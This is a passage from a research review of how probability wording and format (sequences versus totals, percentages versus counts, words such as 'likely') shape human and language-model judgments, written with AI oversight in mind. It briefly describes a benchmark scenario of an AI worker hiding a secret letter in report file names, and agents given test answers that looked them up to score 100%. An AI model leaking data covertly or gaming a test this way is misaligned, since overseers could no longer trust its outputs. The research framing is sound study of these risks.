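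These distances can mislead, because some models respond weakly to everything in a sequence. In the three smallest models, a rise of 10 points in the share of heads raised the estimate by only 4 to 7 points when the model read a sequence, and by 9 to 10 when it read totals. Li and colleagues therefore also fitted a line to the answers after the new tosses:

$$p_{\text{post}}=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa$$

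Here $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old tosses and $\kappa$ is the share in the new ones. The weight of the old evidence, measured in new tosses, is $w=m\,a/S$, where $m$ is the number of new tosses. If a model underreacts equally to old and new tosses, $a$ and $S$ shrink by the same factor and $w$ stays the same. For a correct reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a=64/82$ and $S=16/82$, so $w=64$.

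The correction matters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weights of the sequence and the totals came out nearly equal, at 21 and 22, so its estimates moved by different distances mostly because it responds less to sequences. Both weights are only about a third of what they should be. In the larger models, the weight also depended on the question. The researchers asked some models for the probability of heads on the next toss and also for the expected number of heads in the next 100, which have the same correct answer. Every figure in this table should be 64:

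| Model | Expected heads in 100: sequence | Expected heads in 100: totals | Next toss: sequence | Next toss: totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Qwen3-32B, which did so well on the matched test, gave totals about five times the weight of a sequence when asked for expected heads in 100. On the next-toss question, the largest models weighted the two formats alike but underweighted both. Larger models' weights were no closer to 64 than those of smaller models.

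The number of tosses the totals covered also had little effect on small models' answers. When the stated number rose from 8 to 64, the weight should have grown eightfold. It changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5 in the three smallest models, and grew 15-fold in Qwen3.8-27B.

A probability stated alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. When Li and colleagues told the six smaller models that a source had reported some probability of heads, five of them gave the report as much weight as anywhere from 11 to 288 tosses. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the reported probability at all when asked for the expected number of heads, but did when asked about the next toss.

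Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no running total of the evidence, but reread the text for each answer and recover whatever weight the text makes easy to recover. When they blocked Llama-3.1-8B's access to the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss sequence after it had processed them, those tosses kept only 29% of their former weight. The result fits the idea, but it comes from one small model. For the larger models, their advance predictions about what determines the weight held in five of six cases, and those about the form of the effect held in three of eight.

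Reasoning removed most of the problem. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. The 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either format. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a sequence. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons first, so its result doesn't show how it would do without reasoning.

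These problems involve coin tosses, with one unknown rate and independent outcomes, and a real record of an AI system's behavior is messier. But long-running systems replace old records with summaries to save space. If a model receives the monitor's history of false alarms as a total instead of a log, it may give the same estimate today as it would from the log, but respond quite differently to next week's alarms. No fixed correction would repair this error, because it can go in either direction.

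### Exact probabilities in prose

Problems about coin tosses and screening tests have known answers because they are artificial. In a realistic case, such as whether a particular company will default, we can observe only the outcome, not its probability. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore simulate the world behind each case. They draw a set of hidden factors from a known distribution, apply a fixed rule that decides the outcome, and write a memo that reveals only some of the factors. The correct probability is how often the outcome occurs across all the hidden situations consistent with the memo, with each situation weighted by how likely it is.

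One of the three simulated worlds is an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter. Each of its reports has a 16-letter identifier in the file name. Half the time, the worker puts the secret letter into the identifier at a position that depends on the type of report. Otherwise the letters are random. Suppose the auditor knows that the secret letter is between a and h, and the letter at the relevant position is h. An h would turn up there with probability 1/8 if the worker is leaking and 1/26 if it isn't, so the probability of a leak is

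$$\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/26}=\frac{26}{34}\approx 76.5\%$$

The model has to infer the base rate and the rule about positions from other memos whose outcomes it can see, because the memo gives neither. This task differs from Jhang's, where the prompt contains every number and the model only has to do the calculation. The other two worlds are about whether scientific papers are accepted and whether companies default.

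Dai and colleagues score each stated probability $q$ against the correct one, $p^*$, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over cases:

$$p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{q}+(1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-q}$$

The score is zero when the answer matches the true probability and grows quickly as the two move apart. For a company with a 12.3% chance of default, an answer of 25% scores about 0.05 and an answer of 50% scores about 0.32.

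The comparison covered 16 models, each with 25 example memos. Eight were ordinary text-generating models and eight were decision models, which return probabilities directly. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct probabilities for paper reviews, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did for the other two worlds. Decision models accounted for 10 of the 14 best combinations of price and accuracy.

More examples did not always help. As the number of paper-review memos rose from zero to 50, the average divergence of a decision model called Jev fell from 0.248 to 0.203, while that of GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Each example shows only whether a paper was accepted, not how likely that was. Luna may have given too much weight to a few outcomes, but the experiment didn't test this. On the company-default task, both models improved with more examples.

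Because Dai and colleagues knew the correct probabilities, they could also detect inflated scores. They deliberately gave some AI agents access to the test answers, and many of the agents' programs looked the answers up and scored 100%. Measured against the correct probabilities, the same agents' decisions were on average worse than the best decisions possible from the memos.

Every memo in ProbabilityBench uses the same fixed phrases, so the benchmark doesn't compare formats. But Dai and colleagues prove that a memo has the same correct probability as the underlying data if a reader can recover every visible fact from the text and the text reveals nothing else about the outcome. The first condition is half of what Larkin and Simon call informational equivalence, and the second rules out accidental hints. Anyone who wrote the same cases as tables, lists or free prose under these conditions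 could measure how far each format moves a model from the correct answer.

### How far the human finding carries over

Natural frequencies help people, but in Jhang's results they don't help models that can write out their working. Counts save steps that these models almost never get wrong. Models that must answer at once, however, struggle with the calculation, so a format that shortens it might well help them. The drop in repeated numbers suggests that it does, but this is weak evidence, for the reasons given above.

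The coin-toss tests fit poorly with the idea that counts help because minds are adapted to meeting cases one at a time. People do better with a sequence of cases than with a summary, but estimates from the smallest models in Li and colleagues' study followed totals closely and sequences weakly. New evidence also moved models' estimates about twice as far when it came as a count instead of a list. The larger shift does not show that counts improved accuracy, since a model can move too far. The tests also compared counts with lists, not with percentages.

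So when a model reads the flagged-transcript problem instead of a person, giving it room to work through the calculation matters more than choosing between percentages and counts. The calculation is also worth checking, because when the models in Li and colleagues' study miscounted the tosses, their answers followed the wrong count.

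## How a rate of harm is worded: success or failure, percentage or count

The problems so far required a calculation. Often, though, a report already states the rate of harm, and the overseer only has to decide how serious that rate is. The wording of the rate can affect that decision too.

Suppose a model complies with 1,000 of a million harmful requests. The developer can report that the model complied with 0.1% of them or refused 99.9%. The second version gives the rate of the complement, the outcome that occurs whenever compliance doesn't. The developer can also report the compliance rate with different denominators, as "0.1%", "1 in 1,000" or "1,000 in a million".

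Changing the wording doesn't change the rate, with two provisos. If the model sometimes gives partial help, a refusal rate of 99.9% doesn't imply a compliance rate of 0.1%. And the denominator in a count such as "1 in 1,000" must be only a way of writing the rate, not the number of requests tested, because a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the true rate.

### Naming the success or the failure

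Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes stated as deaths: 400 people would die under the first program, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

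"200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome, but each states only part of it. Readers could easily work out the rest, but the results suggest that many gave more weight to the part they read.

In that problem, people choose between a sure thing and a gamble, while an overseer usually reads a single rate. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews 161 articles on how patients and other lay readers respond to single health probabilities. The review found that framing a probability as a gain or a loss affects how large it seems. This framing was also one of only three presentation choices with moderate to strong evidence of an effect on what people do or intend to do.

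A British survey from 2020 found less evidence that this wording matters. In one experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, about 900 people saw a mock result that gave either the chance of dying from the disease or the chance of surviving it. After correction for the number of comparisons, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how likely they thought death was or how worried they were. Before correction, people who read about survival were slightly less concerned about activities such as going to the cinema (4.61 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale). In an exploratory analysis, their odds of correctly reporting the figure out of 10,000 were about half those of people who read about deaths.

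Giving the rate of the good outcome instead of the bad one also changes how big an improvement looks. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, 68% of general practitioners who imagined themselves as a patient said they would take a drug to cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% said they would take one to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both questions describe a fall in risk from 2% to 1%. But the first gives a relative change in the bad outcome and the second gives the before and after rates of the good one, so the study can't show which difference mattered more.

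### Percentages, counts and large numerators

Counts can make a risk seem larger than the equivalent percentage does. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether patients would harm someone within six months of leaving a mental hospital. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a 2005 review by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, reports how the clinicians responded to another expert's assessment of a "Mr. Jones". Among those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to him would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that patients similar to him had a 20% chance of committing one.

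The review attributes this to people picturing the numerator. In follow-up studies, people given the percentage imagined one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while people given the count imagined violent patients. The review also describes an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

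In a later study, *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) surveyed 226 clinical psychologists interested in forensic work and found a narrower effect. They reasoned that if counts make clinicians more cautious by evoking mental images, a vivid description of the violence should do the same. Counts and vivid descriptions both made psychologists more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities. The original surveys also had low response rates of 28%, 42.6% and 46.6%, according to the data record, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998* (Slovic and Monahan, 2013).

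A larger numerator can even make the smaller of two risks seem greater. *How to make a risk seem riskier* reports that Yamagishi (1997) gave people death rates for well-known causes, some per 100 people and some per 10,000, and had each person rate both kinds. Cancer seemed riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice the first. The effect may be partly due to 24.14 being an awkward number of people.

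Across the wider literature, the evidence is less consistent. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence, from six findings, that percentages and rates such as "10 in 100" seem equally large. The British survey found otherwise. Its researchers showed about 1,770 people five risks of dying from COVID-19, between 0.1% and 20%, and asked them to rate each on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". For the four risks of 1% or more, these are the approximate differences from the ratings of percentages, in points on a 100-point scale:

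| Format | Rated higher than the percentage by |
|---|---|
| x in 100 | 10 points |
| x in 1,000 | 13 points |
| 1 in x | 30 points |

People who rated percentages on an 11-point scale gave similar answers to those who used the slider, except for the 20% risk. This suggests that ratings of percentages weren't low just because people matched each percentage to the same number on the 0-to-100 slider. In a separate experiment, people estimated the risks themselves. Their estimates were highest when they answered in percentages and lowest when they answered in numbers out of 1,000. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor also got lower estimates when clinicians answered in frequencies. Both results make sense if one more person feels like a bigger increase than the equivalent fraction of a percent.

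Context may explain part of the disagreement with the review. In an earlier experiment with 700 people, the British researchers found that "x in 1,000" seemed riskier than a percentage at every level of risk when people saw only the number. When people also saw the risks for men of different ages, the difference was significant only for the 1% risk. When they read a description of the person at risk, the format had no significant overall effect. The description could matter far more than the number, as people rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old with two health conditions higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old.

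Changing the format doesn't always change what people decide. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 240 patients with arthritis or cancer read about a trial with its risks given as frequencies, percentages or words. Between 33% and 36% of each group were willing to join. But with about 80 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

### The dispute over "1 in X"

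The "1 in X" format is unusual because the numerator is always 1 and a larger X means a smaller risk. Ancker and colleagues counted 16 findings in which this format made a probability seem larger or more worrying than other formats did, and six in which it didn't. Two of the 16 held only for some probabilities and some emotional states. The reviewers rated the evidence for the effect as strong.

In the British survey, the "x in 100" and "1 in x" groups both saw the 1% risk worded as "1 in 100", yet their average ratings of it were roughly 20 points apart. The difference disappeared among people who saw the 1% risk first, so it must have come from the risks that other participants had rated before it. An experiment that shows each person a series of "1 in X" risks therefore measures the effect of the series along with that of the format. This doesn't explain away the whole format effect, because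 the comparison covers only the 1% risk, and the two groups saw different wording for the others.

Failure rates are hard for an overseer to compare when their denominators differ. If a table lists one model's rate as "1 in 400" and another's as "3 in 1,000", it is hard to see that the second is higher. With a common denominator, the rates are 2.5 and 3 per 1,000.

### Models give different advice for the same odds

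Language models also respond differently to a chance of success and the equivalent chance of failure. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks for advice on a risky decision, with 60 each on health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that the outcome will not be positive. A neutral version gives the probability of a positive outcome more plainly.

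Each scenario appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, which made 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered each one with "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o mini's recommendation changed most often, in 63.3% of cases. The rates for the other six, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranged from 21.6% to 33.4%. All seven are older than the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models in the coin-toss tests, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

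Only 0.6% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". In 92% of the 2,153 changes, the loss wording turned "uncertain" into "no" (1,301 cases) or "yes" into "uncertain" (681 cases). An evaluator who counted only complete reversals would miss nearly all the changes.

Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% but only 0.11 points when it was 80%. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which version a model had read. They found that the responses to loss wording made the action sound riskier and gave more direct guidance.

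To measure noise, Zhang, Cui and colleagues sent more conversational prompts for 32 of the scenarios to three models, three times each. Answers to the same version differed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed in 34.3%. This comparison rules out ordinary randomness as the cause of the gap, but not the effect of rewording in general. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the framing mattered, because 92% of them were toward caution, which arbitrary rewording would be unlikely to produce.

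The researchers then tried two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. One was an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. The other replaced the original sentence with one that stated both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of none.

| Prompt | Recommendation differed between gain and loss versions |
|---|---|
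| Conversational wording | 34.2% |
| With the instruction | 22.8% |
| With both probabilities stated | 6.7% |

The second remedy's result follows almost automatically from its design. It turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, so the model receives the same prompt twice, and 6.7% is about what re-sending a prompt produces anyway. The remedy is sensible for developers who can rewrite users' questions before the model reads them, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped being sensitive to wording, and the order of the two probabilities could still matter. The instruction is a better test of sensitivity to wording, and it left the rate at about three times the noise level.

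The study compared success rates with the matching failure rates, so it doesn't show whether models also treat "1 in 1,000" differently from 0.1%. It also can't show which advice was better. Whether to invest in a friend's startup, for example, depends on what the user could gain and can afford to lose, and the scenarios mostly leave that out.

### 0.15% of users or more than a million people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Two days later, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn used a count in its headline, *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). Dawn multiplied the percentage by 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people.

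OpenAI's post doesn't contain the 800 million. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, attributes that total to an earlier statement by the company's chief executive. So the percentage and the count are not informationally equivalent, because nobody can get from one to the other without a number from elsewhere. They are also useful for different purposes:

| Figure | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
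| 0.15% of weekly users | How common such conversations are among users, and whether they are becoming more common |
| About 1.2 million people a week | How many people may need help |
| 0.05% of messages | How much of ChatGPT's traffic involves suicidal thoughts, including implicit signs |

If ChatGPT's user base doubled and nothing else changed, the percentage would stay the same and the number of people would double. A regulator checking whether the product is becoming riskier for the average user therefore needs the percentage, while a crisis hotline planning for more calls needs the count. Neither figure gives a yearly total, because the same people may be counted in many weeks.

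The count also makes the estimate look firmer than it is. OpenAI warns that its detection system can't catch a useful share of real cases without some false positives, but the post gives no false-positive rate. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would add about 400,000 people to the weekly count.

No one measured how readers reacted to the two figures, so the contrast is only an illustration. The headline changed the claim as well as the format, turning "indicators of potential" intent into intent. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision* (Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues, 2026), which gave people in Japan recent infection statistics in April 2023. Most had overestimated the risks. The statistics lowered their perceived risk when given as percentages but not as absolute numbers.

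OpenAI's post also describes some results as successes and others as failures. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91%. This change can be described as a 14-percentage-point rise in successes or a 61% drop in failures. For real conversations on the same subject, the post reports that failures fell by about 65% but doesn't give the starting rate, so a reader can't tell whether they fell from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%.

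### When a different response is a mistake

People who respond differently to two wordings aren't always making a mistake, because sometimes one wording contains more information. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* gives the example of "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves out the group and the time period. "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" includes both, and it still would with "10%" in place of "10 in 100". A reader who takes the vague version less seriously may be responding to the missing details. This can't explain the results for Mr. Jones, because both versions referred to patients similar to him.

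The choice of wording can also be informative. A colleague who says that 20 of every 100 such patients become violent, when "a 20% chance" would have been shorter, may mean it as a warning. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so it carries no information about the patient, but the participants don't know that. They may be applying a habit that is reasonable outside the experiment. Some suspicion is justified when reading a company's report. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. An overseer who sees only a refusal rate therefore has reason to work out the number of failures.

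A similar defense applies to the models. A user who mentions the 40% chance that an investment will not pay off may be worried about losing money, so more cautious advice might suit them. Zhang, Cui and colleagues accept that different advice can be justified when the user's preferences are unclear. The change in risk ratings is harder to defend, because the investment is equally risky whether or not the user is worried.

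Even when wording clearly biases a judgment, the bias alone doesn't show which response is wrong. The clinicians' refusal rates of 41% and 21% can't both be right for the same patient and the same risk, but choosing between them requires weighing possible violence against needless confinement. An overseer can weigh such harms in advance. If a company decides before testing not to release a model that complies with more than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, then 0.1%, "1 in 1,000" and "99.9% refused" all lead to the same decision.

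## Words such as likely and unlikely, as people and models read them

A report can also describe harm as "unlikely" instead of giving a number. A word or phrase used this way is called a verbal probability. While 0.1% and "1 in 1,000" give the same rate, "unlikely" fits many rates, so each reader has to decide which one it means.

### From words to numbers

The simplest way to find the probability a word conveys is to ask people which number fits it best. Researchers can also ask what range of numbers the word covers, or show people a number such as 15% and ask which words suit it. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz used all three methods in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* and got very similar results.

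Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mainly of students, medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz also found that "very" and negations such as "un-" roughly halve the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points below 100%, then "very likely" is 15 points below 100%, at 85%, and "unlikely" is 15 points above zero. "Likely" and "unlikely" therefore add up to 85%, whereas exact opposites would add up to 100%.

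The main exception was "possible", which some people took to mean a probability near zero and others a probability near 50%.

### Why people disagree

The average interpretation of a word such as "likely" can be stable even when people disagree a lot about what it means. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviews suggest that each person uses these words fairly consistently, but that people differ widely. One person might use "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another to mean at least 75%.

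How people read a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When the events were equally common, people took it to mean a higher probability for the more severe ones. An overseer might therefore read "unlikely" as a higher probability in a warning about a data leak than in one about a formatting error.

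People also disagree more about negative words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people, about half of them in Australia, to interpret sentences from US intelligence reports. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". One explanation the researchers offer is that people get less practice in judging unlikely events because they are more likely to notice when something happens than when it doesn't.

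Even when people assign two phrases the same probability, the choice between them can affect decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when it was "quite uncertain" that it would. A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability.

### Official scales

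Some organizations try to prevent misunderstandings by publishing a range of numbers for each word. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, compared the scales then used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and by US and UK intelligence. They also derived ranges from how about 340 Americans read the words. They estimated how well each probability fitted each word for each person, averaged the results, and put the boundary between two words where both fitted equally well.

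| Word | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence | Derived from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely ("highly unlikely" in the UK) | under 10% | 5–20% | under 10% | 0–15% |

A probability of 87% was "likely" on the IPCC's scale and "very likely" on the US intelligence scale, but fell into a gap in the UK scale.

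Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. British and Australian participants could consult the IPCC's table, but only 27% of the British and 25% of the Australian best estimates fell within its ranges. The ranges derived from American readers captured 50% and 45%, partly because they are wider. The new range for "very likely", for example, spans 25 percentage points instead of 10. Wider ranges are also less precise. If "very unlikely" covers everything up to 15%, harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 get the same label.

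### Eleven expressions and 19 models

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stood for. The models ranged from small open ones such as Llama3-8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each answered ten times with only a number and ten times with a number and a short explanation. The researchers compared the answers with the averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

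The models' averages put the words in the same order as people's averages did, and the two were nearly equal for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. However, one of the two common human readings of "possible" is also near 50.

Models gave higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words. People's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, as the halving rule predicts, while the models' add up to about 96. The evidence that models inflate negative words more than positive ones is weak. The extra inflation averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.067 in another). When the models also had to explain their answers, the difference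 was not significant.

The choice of benchmark may partly explain the general inflation. The human averages are more than 35 years old, and Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's readings may have changed. When Wintle and colleagues showed people the words without context, the averages were 75 for "likely" and 22 for "unlikely". Their sum, 97, is much closer to the models' total than to the older human total.

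Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but did not reliably bring them closer to people's. It also caused some odd failures. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% probability. In several trials, gpt-oss-20b ignored the word and estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and words. They gave it a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase, then asked in a separate request what number that phrase stood for. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers.

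A model that uses only a few values has to round, so some error is unavoidable. If it uses $k$ evenly spaced values, each one covers a band $100/k$ points wide. A number in the band is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the smallest possible average error is $25/k$ points. A model that always answered 50, whatever the first number was, would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Values used | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
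|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

Four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-5.4 nano, did worse than they would have by always answering 50. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones from the same family.

A low round-trip error shows that a model can recover its own number from a word, but a person may read the word differently. Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 flagged transcripts a 51% probability of being harmful and writes "It is possible that this transcript is harmful." An overseer who takes "possible" to mean 37%, the human average, will expect 370 harmful transcripts, but there will be about 510 if the monitor is well calibrated. An actual overseer may be further off, because many people read the word as a probability near zero.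 If the monitor wrote "even chance" instead of "possible", the overseer's estimate would be close to 510.

An official scale determines which word the model uses, but not how people interpret it. On the US scale in the table, 44% is "unlikely" and 56% is "likely". In the study by Wintle and colleagues, people who read the intelligence reports took "unlikely" to mean 29% and "likely" to mean 73%, on average. Readers who interpreted the words this way would see a 12-point difference between two risks as a 44-point difference.

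### When the model has its own opinion

Petridis and colleagues showed models words such as *likely* on their own. In real text, such a word describes a particular claim, and the model may have learned whether that claim is true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether this knowledge affects how models read the word.

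In a first experiment, 94 people read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and judged how probable Maria thought it was. Nobody could know whether the boss really had two pets. Across 14 expressions, seven of the ten models tested matched the group's typical answers better than the average individual did.

Belem and colleagues then used claims that were plainly true or false, such as one about the capital of Peru. Whether the claim is true should not change the answer, because the question is still about what Maria believes. But six of the better models gave answers averaging 7 points lower for false claims than for true ones. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People's answers changed far less. With 400 more claims, nine of the ten models still showed a significant difference.

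A model that summarizes a report can therefore misstate how confident its author was. Given a text in which scientists thought it "probable" that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that they "conclude" this. When the text said it was "probable" that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, ChatGPT's headline mentioned only a "possible link". The second headline is closer to the truth about vaccines, but it misreports the text.

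These models date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues cite the result, but their test had no speakers or claims, so it can't show whether newer models have the same problem. Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, also reports that models often interpret such words differently from people.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) later studied the words models use about their own answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, they prompted models to answer questions with expressions of uncertainty, then gave each expression the number that best predicted whether the answers containing it were correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" came out at 35.5%, compared with 85.3% for human readers, and "almost certain" at 67.7%, compared with 92%. The exact values deserve little trust, because "likely" came out at zero and "can" got exactly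 the same value as "very likely", which suggests that there was little data for some expressions. But the results show that a model could read "very likely" much as people do and still attach it to answers that are often wrong.

### Everyday judgments

Models and people could agree on what every probability word means and still disagree about how likely something is. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, wrote 210 everyday inferences, such as whether crops died after a drought. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each 30 times.

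Models and people mostly agreed about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they diverged in the middle of the scale, which the models rarely used. Asking for more reasoning made no significant difference in a follow-up with 30 of the inferences.

The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since 30 answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from 30 people. Pooling the answers of all eight models narrowed the gap but did not close it. The inferences have no known correct probabilities, so the study can't show whether people or models were more accurate. The results suggest that a model may seldom have reason to use words for middling probabilities, even when people would use them.

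### Words, numbers or both

Wintle and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the US intelligence scale. People saw the word alone, the word with a link to the full table, the word with a pop-up showing its range, or the word followed by its range in brackets. Each person gave a best estimate and a range for the probability they thought the author meant. The researchers measured the overlap between each person's range and the official one by dividing the part the two ranges shared by the whole span they covered. For example, if a reader said 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the ranges shared 10 of 19 percentage points, or 53%.

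| Format | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates within official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people who had a link or pop-up used it. Among those who did, the overlap was still only 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up.

A numeric range alone may work as well as a word and a range together. In an experiment on NATO's scale of probability words, about 900 people in Canada and the United States saw the full scale and then read a forecast containing a word, a range or both. Their best estimates fell within the official range 40% of the time when the forecast gave only the word, and 69% of the time when it gave the range, with or without the word. The word alone may have done unusually badly here because the forecast was about whether "half" of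 a group of civilians would survive. Many people who saw only the word answered 50%.

Adding a word to a number can make the number harder to interpret. Knapp and co-workers (2016) found that people overestimated the side effects of a cancer treatment more when a word such as "common" accompanied "up to 1 in 10". The order of the word and number also matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and co-workers in which "unlikely [20% chance]" led people to think of outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what could happen, but "20% chance [unlikely]" did not. If a report needs both, the number should probably come first.

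People often prefer words because an exact number can look more precise than the evidence allows. A range avoids this without requiring the reader to interpret a word. Wintle and colleagues also describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its forecasts over eight years, and whose analysts objected at first but got used to them.

Developers can also change which words a model uses. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to phrases based on the probability people attach to each phrase on average. This could correct a mismatch between models and the average reader, but readers would still differ in how they interpret the same phrase. How much users rely on a hedged answer is a separate question from what probability they think the hedge means.

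Hedges can also disappear when software turns text into a chart. *UncertaintyVis* (Zhang, Aurelia and Tang, 2026) presents a system that keeps them. If a text gives a building's size as "nearly 70,000 square meters", the system draws a bar with a wavy top and labels it "~70,000". It handles words that qualify quantities, such as "nearly" and "at least", but not verbal probabilities such as "likely".

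In a test, 12 participants matched charts to the right text 85% of the time and text to the right chart 76% of the time. Bar and pie charts worked well, but the line charts need a redesign. Three quarters of the participants preferred documents with these charts to plain text. The study did not compare these charts with ordinary ones, so the preference may have been for charts in general rather than for the wavy tops.

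## The same data as a table, as text or as a plot in a model's input

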